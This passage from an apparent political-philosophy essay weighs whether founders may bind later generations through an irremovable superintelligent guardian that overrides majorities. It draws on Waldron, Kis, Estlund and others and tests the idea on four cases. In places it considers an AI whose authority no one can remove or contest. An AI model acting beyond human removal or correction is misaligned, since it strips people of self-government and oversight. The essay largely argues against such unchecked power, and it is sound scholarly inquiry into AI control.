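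Another of Waldron's reasons for doubting that courts can fill the gap is that a majority's contempt for a minority is likely to affect the choice of judges and the culture that shapes their rulings. A guardian might avoid this problem, since the people of year 150 did not choose it and it need not share their hatreds, though it might have kept some of the founders'. This would be a reason to trust it more than the courts of the day, but it would not give the guardian a right to rule, because Waldron holds that in such a society no group can claim to speak for the whole.

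### Defence of others

A woman who sees a man strangling somebody may pull him off, even though nobody appointed her and he did not agree to it. She needs only permission to use force, which his attack gives her. She does not need authority over him, because she is not issuing orders that he has a duty to obey. Locke thought that before any government exists, everyone may enforce the law of nature, using enough force to hinder its violation. Defence of others is therefore the most promising way to argue from "the majority may not do this" to "the guardian may stop it".

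Force may be used to defend someone only against a wrongful attack that is under way or about to begin. The force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would protect the victim, and proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. A competent victim can normally refuse to be defended.

In case A, the guardian could warn the majority, shelter the minority, or disable the weapons of anyone who attacked them. If those measures were enough, it would not be justified in also dissolving parliament or imprisoning everyone who voted for the law. A weak defender sometimes has to shoot an attacker because she cannot hold him down. A superintelligent guardian would rarely need to do this, so it is permitted to do less harm. The guardian should not force its help on members of the minority who would rather negotiate or emigrate, but those members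 could not refuse it on behalf of others who wanted it.

A rescue also ends when the attack does. The woman may not move in with the attacker to guard against another attempt, but people live under an override even in decades when nobody plans to hurt anybody. When the founders build a guardian in year 0, the attackers of year 150 have not been born, so the guardian is a preventive measure. Preventive power over people who have done nothing wrong needs a stronger justification than pulling an attacker off his victim. Kaufman and Runnels cite Bosnia, Rwanda and Darfur as evidence that people cannot be relied on to respect the rights of others. Those cases show that the danger is real enough to prepare for, but not that the preparation must include a power that nobody can ever remove. The case for such a power is strongest if it covers only a short, public list of grave attacks.

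It also matters whether the guardian can exercise judgement. A householder who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens his door cannot know whether the visitor will be a burglar or a firefighter, or whether a shout would have been enough. Founders who leave a fixed rule for year 150 have the same problem. A guardian that can assess the situation when it arises is more like a bodyguard, and could respect the conditions of necessity and proportionality. But then its permission to act depends on what is happening in year 150. The founders' instruction can put the guardian in a position to help, but cannot expand what it is permitted to do.

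### Whether it matters how the founders adopted the override

The founders might try to strengthen the guardian's permission by adopting the override in an exceptionally democratic way, say after ten years of debate and with 95% of the vote. Waldron argues that the way people adopt an arrangement cannot make it democratic. If they voted to experiment with dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let them, but they would still get a dictatorship. The same would be true if an electorate disenfranchised some of its members or chose a president for life. A guardian that nobody can remove resembles a president for life, although its powers may be narrower, and the founders' 95% vote would not make it democratic.

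González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, replies that Waldron is only half right. Political rights, such as voting and free speech, make up the form of government, and whether they are democratic depends entirely on their content. Japan's postwar electoral law rests on the constitution the occupiers imposed, but it is democratic because it lets people choose and dismiss their officials and forbids denying anyone the vote on grounds such as race or sex. In Spain, a 2002 law allowed parties linked to terrorism to be banned, and the Supreme Court outlawed the Basque party Batasuna the next year. Critics said this effectively disenfranchised about 200,000 voters, while supporters said it protected democracy from its enemies. A large majority in parliament had passed the law, but González-Ricoy notes that the dispute was mostly about its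 content.

He argues that non-political rights and policies are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them. The content of Italy's ban on nuclear energy is not especially democratic. If the ban is democratic, that is because Italians chose it in a 1987 referendum and confirmed it in another in 2011. By the same test, Japan's postwar ban on forced marriage was undemocratic because it came from the occupiers.

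This reply helps the founders only while they are alive. González-Ricoy defends the idea that a people can democratically precommit itself, and he accepts the comparison between a people and an individual for the sake of argument. A later generation is a new party that took no part in the adoption, so it cannot inherit the democratic credentials that come from taking part. In year 150, a rule protecting elections could still be democratic in content, as Japan's electoral law was. But a ban on nuclear energy that the founders had entrusted to the guardian would be an order from strangers, however many founders had voted for it.

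González-Ricoy also classes the right not to be tortured as non-political, so a ban on torture would lose its democratic credentials too. But a rule can be undemocratic in origin and still be justified. Foreigners wrote Japan's law against forced marriage, but that gave no Japanese man a claim to force a woman into marriage. For a new party, a non-political rule therefore has to be justified by its content alone. The bans on torture and forced marriage can be, because they protect people from other people's force. The ban on nuclear energy cannot be justified in that way unless somebody shows that using nuclear energy would violate people's rights.

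### Rules that make collective choice possible

Some rights are hard to classify as political or non-political. People who are starving, or whom the police can arrest at will, cannot make much use of a vote. González-Ricoy calls protections against such conditions procedural preconditions of democracy and admits that people disagree about which rights qualify. Some theorists include very few, whereas Habermas, as González-Ricoy reads him, includes every basic right, including protection against technological risks. Founders who wanted to entrench a policy they favoured could probably present it as a precondition of democracy.

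Holmes makes a more disciplined argument that a group cannot decide anything without a settled procedure. The legal scholar John Hart Ely similarly argued that judges do not act undemocratically when they strike down laws that close off the political process. Like Thompson's principle, these arguments do not depend on a collective self that lasts through time.

According to Kis, Waldron answers Holmes that fixing a procedure is only "pre-decision". A community that agrees to settle disputes by majority vote has not ruled out any particular result, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the Sirens. Waldron therefore thinks Holmes has not defended precommitment at all. Kis replies that people who choose a procedure for its accuracy do mean to exclude some bad results. He may be right, but this gives the people of year 150 a reason to choose their procedure carefully, not to keep the founders'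 procedure.

Waldron also rejects Ely's idea that questions about democracy can be decided by undemocratic means without loss. He imagines that British politicians cannot agree on electoral reform, so the Queen loses patience and imposes a form of proportional representation. Even if the new system is more democratic, something has gone wrong, because she has settled a question that belonged to the people. New Zealand, by contrast, settled the same question with two referendums.

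The example counts heavily against a guardian that chooses between electoral systems, but less against one that blocks the abolition of elections. British voters were entitled to choose either system, and the Queen took that choice from them. Nobody is entitled to take away everybody else's vote, so the majority in case B would lose less if the guardian stopped it. It would still lose the chance to recognise the limit and keep to it on its own. Waldron would add that people reasonably disagree about where such limits lie.

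### Judging entrenchment by its content

In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (*German Law Journal*, 2024), Hohnerlein proposes judging every entrenched rule by its content. He rejects the common view that constitutions deserve to prevail because so many people helped make them or agreed to them. A broad consensus can fade, and it is then unclear why a minority should be able to keep the rule in force. In his view, higher law exists to make majority decisions acceptable to everyone, including those who were outvoted. Rules that protect the democratic process or respect for individuals can serve this purpose, but those that protect cultural traditions or economic policies usually cannot.

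Even a rule about elections can entrench too much. Under the system Chile inherited from the Pinochet dictatorship, each constituency had two seats, and one list of candidates could win both only if it got twice as many votes as any other. The two main coalitions therefore usually took one seat each. Changing the system required a four-sevenths vote in both chambers, which let the right block reform until 2015. Hohnerlein objects to stopping a majority from changing a particular electoral system when a constitution could set general standards of fairness instead. He does not think the system itself was obviously unfair, since many democracies use first-past-the-post voting.

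His example of an entrenched tradition is the Irish constitution of 1937, which banned divorce, required the state to punish blasphemy, and spoke of mothers' duties in the home. Most of the population shared these values for decades, but the drafters ignored the objections of women who did not. An Irish amendment needs only a simple majority in each house and a referendum, so voters were able to allow divorce in 1995 and same-sex marriage in 2015, and to remove the blasphemy clause in 2018. Under an override written in 1937, voters would still be living by the drafters' idea of a good family.

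Hohnerlein thinks only a very small core should be unamendable. That core is the idea that free and equal persons govern themselves through law, which he considers beyond reasonable disagreement. He wants the detailed list of rights to stay open to interpretation and amendment. Like Elster, he assumes that people can still act outside an unamendable clause. People could not do this under a guardian, so an override should cover even less than the core he would make unamendable.

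Hohnerlein's test improves on any appeal to the founders' good intentions, and a new party can apply it without caring who the founders were. However, it does not entitle an outsider to enforce a rule, even an acceptable one. Hohnerlein asks which rules may limit a majority, and he has in mind courts and amendment procedures that belong to the society they limit.

### Harm to others and choices about oneself

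Case A fits the limited-authority argument best. The majority is withdrawing protection from people who want to keep it, and defence of others allows the guardian to protect those people for as long as the danger lasts. The majority can still pass its law, publish it and argue for it, but the guardian may stop anyone from using it to hurt people. This holds whether or not the founders had authority over year 150, because keeping the majority from attacking its neighbours is not governing it.

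When the threat is less extreme, people disagree about which rights belong on the list. In Switzerland, voters have banned the construction of minarets. Someone who thinks this violates the rights of Muslims may well be right, but the ban is much less like an attack than the vote in case A, and a force that overrode Swiss voters to get minarets built would be hard to justify as a rescue. People also disagree about whom a right protects. In 1983 Irish voters added a clause to the constitution that recognised the right to life of the unborn, and in 2018 they voted to let parliament legislate on abortion. Many supporters of the clause thought it protected a basic right against killing, while many opponents thought it violated the basic rights of women. A guardian instructed to protect "the right not to be killed" would have to take a side, however emphatically the founders had stated that right.

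Anybody may stop voting, and if all the voters of year 150 lost interest in elections, the guardian could not force them to the polls. But in case B the 60% give up their own votes and also take away those of the 40% and of everyone born later. One of Waldron's arguments supports the majority. If everyone has a right when people vote to abolish it, he says, they make that decision under conditions that even defenders of the right should accept. Only later decisions are suspect, because they come from a society without the right. This may make the vote itself legitimate, but the government that rules afterwards in case B would still have no claim to the obedience of people who never got a vote.

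The guardian could therefore let the majority hold its referendum and then prevent the result from becoming permanent. It might keep the electoral roll and the means of holding a ballot, and protect anyone who called for a new vote. That might not be enough for the 40%, who would have no vote in the meantime. If the new rulers would use that time to imprison their opponents, the guardian would have grounds to act sooner. In either case, it could not insist on the founders' electoral system, parliament or voting age.

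In case D, the limited-authority argument counts against the override. The majority is lifting a ban, so it imposes nothing on anyone. There is no attacker, and the people the guardian would supposedly defend have declined its help. If individuals have a basic right to decide what kind of people to become, the founders are the ones who would violate it. Dworkin held that a community cannot claim its members' obedience if it dictates their fundamental ethical convictions. Waldron is not sure he accepts this, so a right to change one's own motives is open to dispute. But the founders' case is no stronger without such a right, because they must still show that the change would violate someone's rights.

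Suppose people could choose a change to human nature that removed all reluctance to hurt others. The choice would affect more people than the chooser, as choosing to drive drunk does. But most people who made the change might never attack anybody, and a guardian that could stop each attack as it began would have little reason to forbid the change to everyone. It would have more reason if the change made attacks impossible to detect in time. Or suppose employers began to hire only people who had made the change. Refusing would then limit people's job prospects, and some people would no longer call the choice voluntary. A rule protecting those who refuse would solve that problem and leave everyone else free to choose. The founders could still list "the right to an unaltered human nature", but calling their ideal a right would not give anyone else a claim that their neighbours should live up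 to it.

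## Waldron's objection that entrenchment overrides reasonable disagreement

Founders who write "the right to an unaltered human nature" into an override are stating an opinion about rights. Waldron argues that the same is true of anything else they might list, because people who care about rights disagree about which rights exist and what each requires. An entrenched rule prevents later people from replacing the founders' opinion with their own, so that opinion prevails in every later dispute without anyone having to argue for it again.

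### The circumstances of politics

Waldron argues that politics is necessary when people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. He calls these conditions the "circumstances of politics." In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) points out that not every disagreement needs a common answer. Members of a society can continue to differ over the meaning of *Hamlet* or the value of a purely contemplative life, but they need a common rule on the rights of criminal suspects because the police have to follow one even while people disagree about it.

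These disputes concern the core of rights as well as their edges. Two people devoted to free speech can disagree about whether the law may ban racist hate speech, and both can regard this as a central question about that right. A bill of rights seldom settles such disagreements, and Waldron thinks its bland wording serves to get around them. He is not a relativist about these questions. He accepts that there may be a correct answer about hate speech, but thinks reasonable people can still deny it.

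People disagree about whether a majority's decision violates rights, so a rule that the decision stands unless it does would only restart the argument. They need a procedure that both sides can accept while they go on disagreeing, and Waldron favours majority voting because it gives each person's opinion the same weight. It therefore matters who makes a decision, apart from whether the decision is right. For example, a mother on a bus is entitled to decide whether to punish her child, even if another passenger knows better whether the child deserves it.

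### Why a change of opinion is not a lapse

Defenders of precommitment have often described later voters as mad or drunk. Rothwell quotes the American senator John Potter Stockton, who called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments", and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who compared a constitution to Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk.

Waldron's answer is in "Disagreement and Precommitment", a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999). As Kis reports it, Ulysses is one man in two states of mind, one clearly worse than the other, whereas a society is many people who disagree in good faith. Suppose 70% of people think a practice violates rights in year 0, but only 40% think so in year 150. Both opinions had intelligent supporters at both dates, and only the number of people holding each has changed. An override lets the 70% in year 0 prevail over the 60% in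 year 150 who don't think the practice violates rights. Waldron sees no reason to regard the founders' opinion as the society's real one and the later opinion as an aberration. He accepts rules that slow a decision down, but rejects the idea that one side of a disagreement about principle must be sick.

Waldron also complains that fear of majorities rests on a "predatory view of human nature", which he finds especially awkward for people who believe in rights. Calling somebody a bearer of rights partly means trusting him to weigh his own interests responsibly against other people's, and voters need the same ability. Nobody accuses US Supreme Court justices of failing to take rights seriously when they settle a question about rights by five votes to four. In the 1960s, Britain's parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death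 penalty for murder, after debates that Waldron thinks refute the claim that legislators cannot handle such questions.

A defender of the override can accept most of this and still want protection, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large cheque without thinking its clerks are thieves. The link between having rights and having good judgement is also looser than Waldron suggests, since a newborn has a right not to be killed but no sense of justice. But Kis, who does not side with Waldron here, says we must make the same assumptions about the motives of everyone involved. If the voters of year 150 might be predators, so might the founders, and the founders would be writing rules that nobody could correct.

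### What the 2006 argument assumes

Waldron's 2006 essay is about courts with the power to refuse to apply laws that an elected legislature has passed. He makes four assumptions about the society he has in mind:

- Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, with a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage.
- Its courts are also in good order, but are mostly unelected.
- Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
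- They disagree persistently, substantially and in good faith about what that commitment requires.

Waldron thinks some laws will be just and some unjust, and that people will disagree about which are which. He acknowledges that his argument may fail if any of its four assumptions does, and that some countries may need judicial review to guard against legislative failings over sex, race or religion.

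If Waldron's assumptions hold in year 150, his argument is stronger against a guardian than against a court. Judges belong to the society whose laws they review, and others replace them when they retire or die, but nobody could replace the guardian. If the assumptions fail, his argument no longer counts against overriding the majority, although that alone does not show that a guardian should take over. The founders cannot know 150 years ahead whether the assumptions will hold, and an override that applied either way would overrule a conscientious democracy as readily as a vicious one.

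### Why the objection survives a change of parties

The objection doesn't depend on whether humanity is one self. If founders and later generations are one continuing agent, that agent has changed its mind. A person who gives up the religion of her youth after years of thought would not expect her younger self to keep a veto. If the later generation is a new party, the override imposes strangers' opinions on it. In both cases, people disagreed at the founding and still do, and the override favours one side because it held the majority then.

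This is also why the objection still applies to arguments that try to do without a collective self. They defend the order by what it protects rather than by claiming that later people gave it, so Waldron can still ask who gets to decide what needs protecting. A trustee must protect the beneficiaries' interests, but people disagree about what those interests are. Justice may require leaving enough water for year 250, but people disagree about how much is enough and whether a desalination plant is a fair substitute. Basic rights limit every majority, but people disagree about which rights are basic.

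A defender could try to use Waldron's respect for voting to support the founders. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) lists three usual grounds for deciding by majority: it is efficient, it tends to find the best decision, and it respects people as political equals. The defender could argue that if equality matters, the founders' votes should still count after they die. If 95% of the founders supported the override and 60% of an equally large population now opposes it, about two thirds of all the votes ever cast are in favour.

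One reply, suggested by the circumstances of politics, is that people share a vote because they have to live together under the result, and the founders no longer do. If everyone who ever lives under a rule had a vote on it, people not yet born would have one too, and nobody knows how they would vote.

### Better procedures in place of clearer heads

Kis argues for committing to the most reliable procedure on the grounds that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, a difference he calls epistemic asymmetry. This difference replaces Ulysses's lapse in the argument, so Kis does not have to assume that the losing side is deluded.

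One of his illustrations is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 11 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 0.6 probability of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability of this is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. This is about 0.75, so the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. With 101 such voters, the probability rises to about 0.98.

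The effect reverses when voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 25% of the time, and one among 101 people about 2% of the time. The result also depends on voters judging independently, because 11 people who all copy the same neighbour are no more reliable than the neighbour.

Kis doubts that each voter's accuracy stays the same as an electorate grows. A voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, so has little reason to spend time becoming informed. Ignorance can also bias everyone in the same direction, as when people underestimate what public services cost because they do not see all the taxes that pay for them. Members of a parliament have time, paid advisers and votes that may well matter, and they must win support outside their own social group. Kis concludes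 that a representative assembly is more likely to be right than a direct popular vote, and he hopes to defend judicial review along similar lines.

His argument answers part of Waldron's objection, because it gives a reason to prefer one decision to another without calling anyone mad. It may also give a dissenter a reason to accept defeat. If her community uses the most reliable procedure available, she has evidence that it is trying to treat its members as equals, whereas if it keeps using a worse one, she may suspect that the majority likes that procedure's bias.

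The founders might claim this kind of advantage. According to González-Ricoy, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman distinguishes rare periods of constitution-making, in which citizens argue at length and reach wide agreement, from ordinary politics, in which citizens are apathetic and their representatives trade votes. Founders who argued at length might be more reliable than later voters who did not. Condorcet's assumptions also seem to favour a wide margin. If 100 founders voted 95 to 5 for a rule and 100 later voters split 60 to 40 against it, and all were independent and equally likely to be right, the founders' lead of 90 votes would be much stronger evidence than the later lead of 20.

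But the founders voted on a general rule for circumstances they had to imagine, whereas the people of year 150 are voting on a definite proposal after another century and a half of experience. They can also read the founders' arguments. If the later group has debated for years, as in case D, Ackerman's distinction does not favour the founders either.

Waldron has a more general doubt about choosing procedures by their results. A libertarian will look for institutions that are likely to protect free markets, and a social democrat for institutions that are likely to promote equality, so they will not agree on a design. Kis replies that we can find some evidence of a procedure's reliability without first settling which decisions are correct, for example by checking whether the people deciding are informed and have reason to listen to others. In his later essay, Waldron allows arguments of this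 type. He accepts that people can look for the procedure most likely to find the truth about rights, whatever it is, but he doesn't think that this favours courts over legislatures.

### When the better procedure is a superintelligence

If the guardian were correct about rights 99 times out of 100, it would be more accurate than the majority of 11 and even the majority of 101, and that alone would be a reason to let it decide.

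Basing the guardian's authority on its accuracy would justify more than a limited override. Its authority would extend beyond the founders' list to matters such as taxes and schools. It should also disregard the founders whenever it judges them wrong. If it concluded that the change in case D was harmless, the founders' belief that the change was ruinous would carry no weight, and the guardian's authority could no longer rest on their instruction.

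Kis can avoid this result because he does not think reliability is enough. In his model, the people who authorise a decision-maker must also keep it under adequate control. He accepts Dworkin's view that in a self-governing community the citizens rule their officials "in the final analysis". A guardian that the people of year 150 could not dismiss would fail this condition, however often it was right, though an adviser they could dismiss might meet it.

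It is also unclear how anyone would know the guardian was right so often. The philosopher David Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, observes that people seldom check a method against truths they already know. They look for reasons to think it would find the truth, whatever the truth is, and its success on other questions can be one such reason. A guardian that had accurately predicted droughts and the effects of laws for a century would deserve trust on similar matters, and many disputes about rights depend partly on facts. But two people could agree on every fact about the change in case D and still disagree about whether it made human life worse, and a record of accurate predictions gives much less reason to trust the guardian on that question.

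Waldron would object even to a reliable guardian. He cites Dworkin's concession that rule by philosopher-kings would involve a loss of self-government even if they always improved the income tax. Waldron extends the point to decisions about democracy and rights. He thinks citizens who get such a decision wrong can at least take comfort in having made their own mistake rather than having somebody else's forced on them.

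That is little comfort to the 5% in case A, who voted against the mistake and will be the ones to suffer from it. Proving a loss also doesn't prove that it outweighs everything else. *In Defense of Judicial Review* makes this reply about courts: their critics must show that the loss of procedural legitimacy exceeds the gain from better results. Waldron considers the evidence about courts' results inconclusive, so for him the procedural objection settles the matter. If a guardian were reliable enough, the evidence about results could become conclusive, and people would have to weigh the lives and liberties it saved against the self-government it took away. This comparison favours the guardian most when the harm is extreme and the guardian rarely intervenes.

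The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed a human version of this veto, an "epistocratic veto" with which people selected for their competence could block laws but not make them. Goldstein reports in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* that critics of such schemes have questioned their legitimacy, their claims to better judgement, their openness to abuse and their demographic effects. A superintelligent guardian belonging to no social group might escape the complaints about judgement and demographics. But the complaint about legitimacy would be just as strong, and the danger of abuse would be much greater because no one could resist the guardian.

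### Whether the objection also defeats majority rule

Estlund argues that Waldron's premises threaten the majority as well as the court. He finds three claims in Waldron's work that cannot all be true:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis beyond reasonable objection.
- No view about justice, fairness or legitimacy is beyond reasonable disagreement.
- A fair process of deliberation and majority voting makes decisions legitimate.

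The second claim implies that people can reasonably reject the third. If the first claim is also true, majority rule is illegitimate, and so is every other form of government. Estlund thinks Waldron should give up the second claim and accept that some objections to majority rule are unreasonable, even when the people who make them are neither crazy nor vicious.

When Estlund first presented this criticism, Waldron answered that people may have no duty to obey a law that cannot be justified to them, but that the state may still enforce it against them. Estlund replied that the state could then have enforced the best laws without holding a vote. Waldron's answer would be even riskier in an argument about guardians, because a guardian needs only permission to use force and does not need people to feel obliged to obey it. If officials may coerce people who reasonably reject their authority, the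 founders can argue that a guardian may too.

Estlund also doubts that fairness explains why majorities should rule, because tossing a coin is equally fair. Waldron replies that majority voting gives everyone the highest equal chance of deciding the result. In a group of 11, one person's vote is decisive if the other ten split five to five, which happens about 25% of the time if each of them is equally likely to vote either way. Adopting the opinion of one member drawn at random would give each a chance of only about 9%. But Estlund points out that each member's chance falls as the group grows, so this standard would favour tiny assemblies, whereas Waldron wants large ones. Estlund thinks the real attraction of a large and varied assembly is that its debates make wise decisions more likely.

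If Estlund is right, disagreement alone does not defeat an override, because every account of political authority has to treat some objections as unreasonable. But he also argues that people could reasonably doubt that any proposed elite is wise about morality without having the same doubt about a large and diverse body that deliberates and votes. People living under a guardian could have this doubt even if they knew it was more intelligent than they were, because intelligence does not guarantee good values. A defender of the guardian therefore needs a basis for its authority that is at least as hard to reasonably reject as the basis for majority rule.

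### Equal votes and equal treatment

Waldron argues that equal respect requires majority rule. Beitz holds that respect also depends on how a decision treats people. Waldron replies that a divided society cannot use this test, because its members disagree about which results show respect, and building one view of respect into the procedure would slight those who hold other views. Eisgruber objects that majority rule itself expresses a controversial view of equal respect, one that hardly anyone accepts without qualification. If no procedure is neutral, people have to defend their choice on its merits, and Waldron cannot treat majority rule as the default.

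Even so, Eisgruber accepts Waldron's idea that a people should govern itself by its own judgements about justice, but he denies that only a legislature can carry them out. A voter chooses anonymously between a few candidates, gives no reasons, and may think only of his own income, so elections can be a poor guide to what people believe is right. Americans already shield the Federal Reserve, their central bank, from direct electoral control because they think it will serve them better that way. Eisgruber defends judicial review for the same reason. The justices hold their posts for life and have no career to advance, but politicians choose them partly for their opinions, so they seldom stray far from the public's views. Whittington (2002), in *An Indispensable Feature*, also thinks Waldron's starting point may leave room for something like judicial review.

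Waldron's objection might hold against the guardian even if it fails against courts, because the guardian has only half of what Eisgruber values in a judge. It may be free of personal ambition, but its connection to public opinion ended when the founders died. Supreme Court appointments continually bring in people with newer views, whereas a guardian bound by its original instruction would still be applying the views of year 0.

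Eisgruber also thinks a good theory should take into account that hardly any modern democracy relies on a legislature alone. González-Ricoy reports that 101 of the 106 constitutions ratified between 1985 and 2008 gave courts the final power of constitutional review. This shows that many people consider such courts compatible with democracy, but it is weak evidence for an override, because those who adopted these constitutions could usually amend them and replace the judges.

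### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell thinks both sides of the debate wrongly assume that commitments have to be self-chosen. If she is right, the people of year 150 may have commitments even though they never adopted those of the founders.

Waldron could agree with her, since he already assumes that citizens are committed to rights. He asks who should decide what that commitment requires. Three sisters may owe care to their ageing father without having promised it, and still disagree about whether he should move to a nursing home. Their shared duty does not entitle the eldest to decide for the others, much less entitle a great-grandfather who left instructions.

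Waluchow makes a related reply, finding "considerable truth" in the Ulysses metaphor despite deep disagreement about what the rights in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms imply in practice. People can share an abstract commitment to free speech for centuries, but a guardian has to block particular decisions, and it can't choose which ones without taking a side in the disagreement.

### Where disagreement is reasonable in the four cases

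Waldron writes that anything people disagree about in good faith is "up for grabs" in a democracy. How much this protects the majority of year 150 depends on whether its disagreement with the founders is in good faith.

The vote in case A hardly reflects reasonable disagreement. A person committed to individual and minority rights can favour many harsh laws, but not one that leaves his neighbours open to robbery and assault because of their group. The vote is therefore strong evidence that Waldron's third assumption has failed. But people do reasonably disagree about other laws that burden a minority, such as whether religious freedom entitles a small sect to exemptions from laws that apply to everyone. A guardian that overruled a majority on that question would be doing what Waldron condemns. An instruction to "protect minorities" would cover both kinds of law, so the founders would have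 to describe the attack they fear much more precisely.

In case B, the force of Waldron's objection depends largely on what replaces elections. Reasonable people disagree about the voting age, campaign finance and proportional representation, and they may even disagree about whether to hold elections at all. Eisgruber notes that Aristotle thought elections aristocratic and considered choosing officials by lot more democratic. If the people of year 150 want to fill their parliament by lottery and keep the power to change back, a rule against abolishing elections would overrule a serious democratic proposal. But if a majority ends self-government for good, Waldron's objection applies to that majority, because its opinion prevails over the opinions of everyone who would otherwise vote in year 160. If reasonable disagreement is a reason to let people decide, it can hardly justify permanently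 taking that power away, even though the majority's defenders could cite Thomas Hobbes, who argued against democracy in good faith.

Case C contains a good deal of reasonable disagreement, for instance about how fast technology will improve or how much risk one generation may impose on another, but the majority has a weaker claim to settle it. Critics of majority rule often say that it makes people judges in their own case. Waldron replies that this complaint makes sense only when one party shuts another out of the decision, and that a community voting on everyone's rights shuts nobody out. The vote in case C does shut people out, since those who will need the resource in year 250 do not exist yet. The founders had no mandate from those people either, so their exclusion supports a constraint only where the dispute is no longer reasonable. People may differ over whether later generations will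 need 300 units of water or 400, but it is much harder to maintain in good faith that they will need none, or that someone will surely find a solution.

Case D fits Waldron's objection best. Informed people have argued for years about what makes a human life go well, and they still disagree. If the change affects only those who choose it, a society may be able to leave that dispute unsettled, as it can with the dispute about the contemplative life. The founders' rule would instead impose one answer on everybody. If the change were heritable, or put pressure on people who refused it, society would need some common rule, but reasonable people would disagree about that rule too.

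### Who may say that a disagreement is unreasonable

The founders might instruct the guardian to respect reasonable disagreement and block only what nobody could defend in good faith. Somebody would then have to decide which disagreements are reasonable. If the later majority decides, it will find its own position reasonable and the override will block nothing. If the founders decide in advance, their opinion about what is reasonable overrides later opinions, which is what Waldron objects to. If the guardian decides, its opinion overrides everyone else's.

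The guardian could look for evidence that does not depend on the founders' views, such as who is on each side. In case D, the disagreement probably runs through every family and profession, while in case A almost everyone who stands to lose is on the same side. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because the richest 5% might be just as united against a fair wealth tax. To tell the cases apart, the guardian has to judge what each group is losing, which is a judgement about rights.

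Every arrangement has this problem, because someone always has the last word and so rules on whether his own view is acceptable. Waldron takes this as a reason to give the last word to a body in which everyone affected has an equal voice. His conclusion is persuasive when the answer depends on who gives it, as in case D. It is less persuasive in case A, where the founders, a court, most later citizens and nearly any guardian would agree that the majority has no reasonable defence. They could still disagree about which of them should have the power to stop the majority.

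## Who applies the override and who may change it

Even if everyone agrees that the guardian should be the one to act, it still has to interpret the founders' instruction, which Ulysses's crew never had to do. Founders who fear dangers they cannot picture will write something like "allow no fundamental change to human motivation", and somebody has to decide what those words cover.

### The objection from independent judgement

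Judges who apply an abstract principle to a disputed law have to form their own view of what the principle requires, and that view then binds everyone else. Waldron thinks this undermines the Ulysses defence even if nobody disagrees about principles. Kis calls this the objection from independent judgement.

In case D, suppose doctors in year 150 can lift severe depression, end jealousy, or make people care about strangers as much as about their own children. Lifting depression looks like medicine, while making people care equally about strangers looks like what the founders feared. The founders' wording doesn't settle whether people may rid themselves of jealousy, so the guardian will decide that for everyone. The founders could leave the guardian less to decide by listing the exact brain circuits that nobody may alter, but the list would miss techniques invented later and might ban harmless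 ones.

Kis replies that the objection applies equally to elected legislatures, which Waldron admires. Members of parliament also vote on their own judgement, and Rousseau concluded that people who live under laws made by representatives have put themselves into servitude. So Waldron too needs to explain how people can govern themselves through others who use their own judgement.

Kis rejects the argument that, since no single voter among millions can instruct anybody, self-government requires only equal treatment. He imagines a counting machine that sometimes, at random, counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. It treats all voters alike, but they would rightly feel insulted because it ignores what they meant by their votes. The people of year 150 could make the same complaint about a guardian that treated them all with perfect fairness but ignored what they had decided.

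Kis's own explanation starts from the fact that an order like Ulysses's is binding and given in advance. People who want a decision-maker to use its judgement cannot give it binding orders in advance, but they can still take binding action afterwards, by overruling a decision or removing whoever made it. Voters control representatives mostly by removing them, and the threat of removal guides representatives between elections.

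Judges need a different kind of control from politicians, who sometimes go along with voters they know to be mistaken because they fear for their seats. Kis wants courts to be free of that pressure. He points out that elected officials appoint the judges and that any individual with a complaint can bring a case. Parliament can overrule a judgment by amending the constitution, which should be difficult but possible for a broad and lasting coalition. It can also make the court reconsider by passing a revised version of a law the court has struck down.

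### Which of these controls would work on a guardian

The people of year 150 had no say in appointing the guardian, but they might find it easier to reach than any court has been. If it could talk to millions of people at once, it could hear everyone who wanted to argue that the ban does not cover the jealousy treatment. But these hearings would give them no control if the guardian always ruled against them.

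Passing revised laws would also achieve less with a guardian than with a court. The exchange that Kis describes can end in agreement because judges retire or change their minds and elections replace majorities. A guardian tied to its original instruction might accept a revised law that met its objection, such as one that allowed only reversible treatments. People would learn which laws the guardian would accept, but they could not change its standard for accepting them.

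That leaves overruling the guardian's decisions and removing it. The founders can allow or forbid both when they write the override.

### What Rawls's and Habermas's standards would demand

People can use these powers well only if they can tell when the guardian has gone wrong. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost examines a superintelligence with limited powers, which people may override and must reauthorise at regular intervals, and finds that even this arrangement fails four of six standards. Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of the failures, but new political theory would be needed to address the other two, which are that people could not follow the system's reasons and could not effectively contest its decisions.

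Rawls holds that the use of power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and reasonably accept the reasons behind it, so a guardian whose reasoning is beyond human understanding fails his standard. Habermas holds that legitimate law comes out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A guardian that explains itself perfectly still fails this standard, because it is not one of the citizens and because the founders finished their discussion before anybody in year 150 was born.

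Rost separates reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and did not let it determine a sentence. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so publishing it would have solved the problem. Publication would not help with a system whose thinking no human could follow, and Rost expects a superintelligence to be such a system because it would lose its advantage if it reasoned only in ways that people understand.

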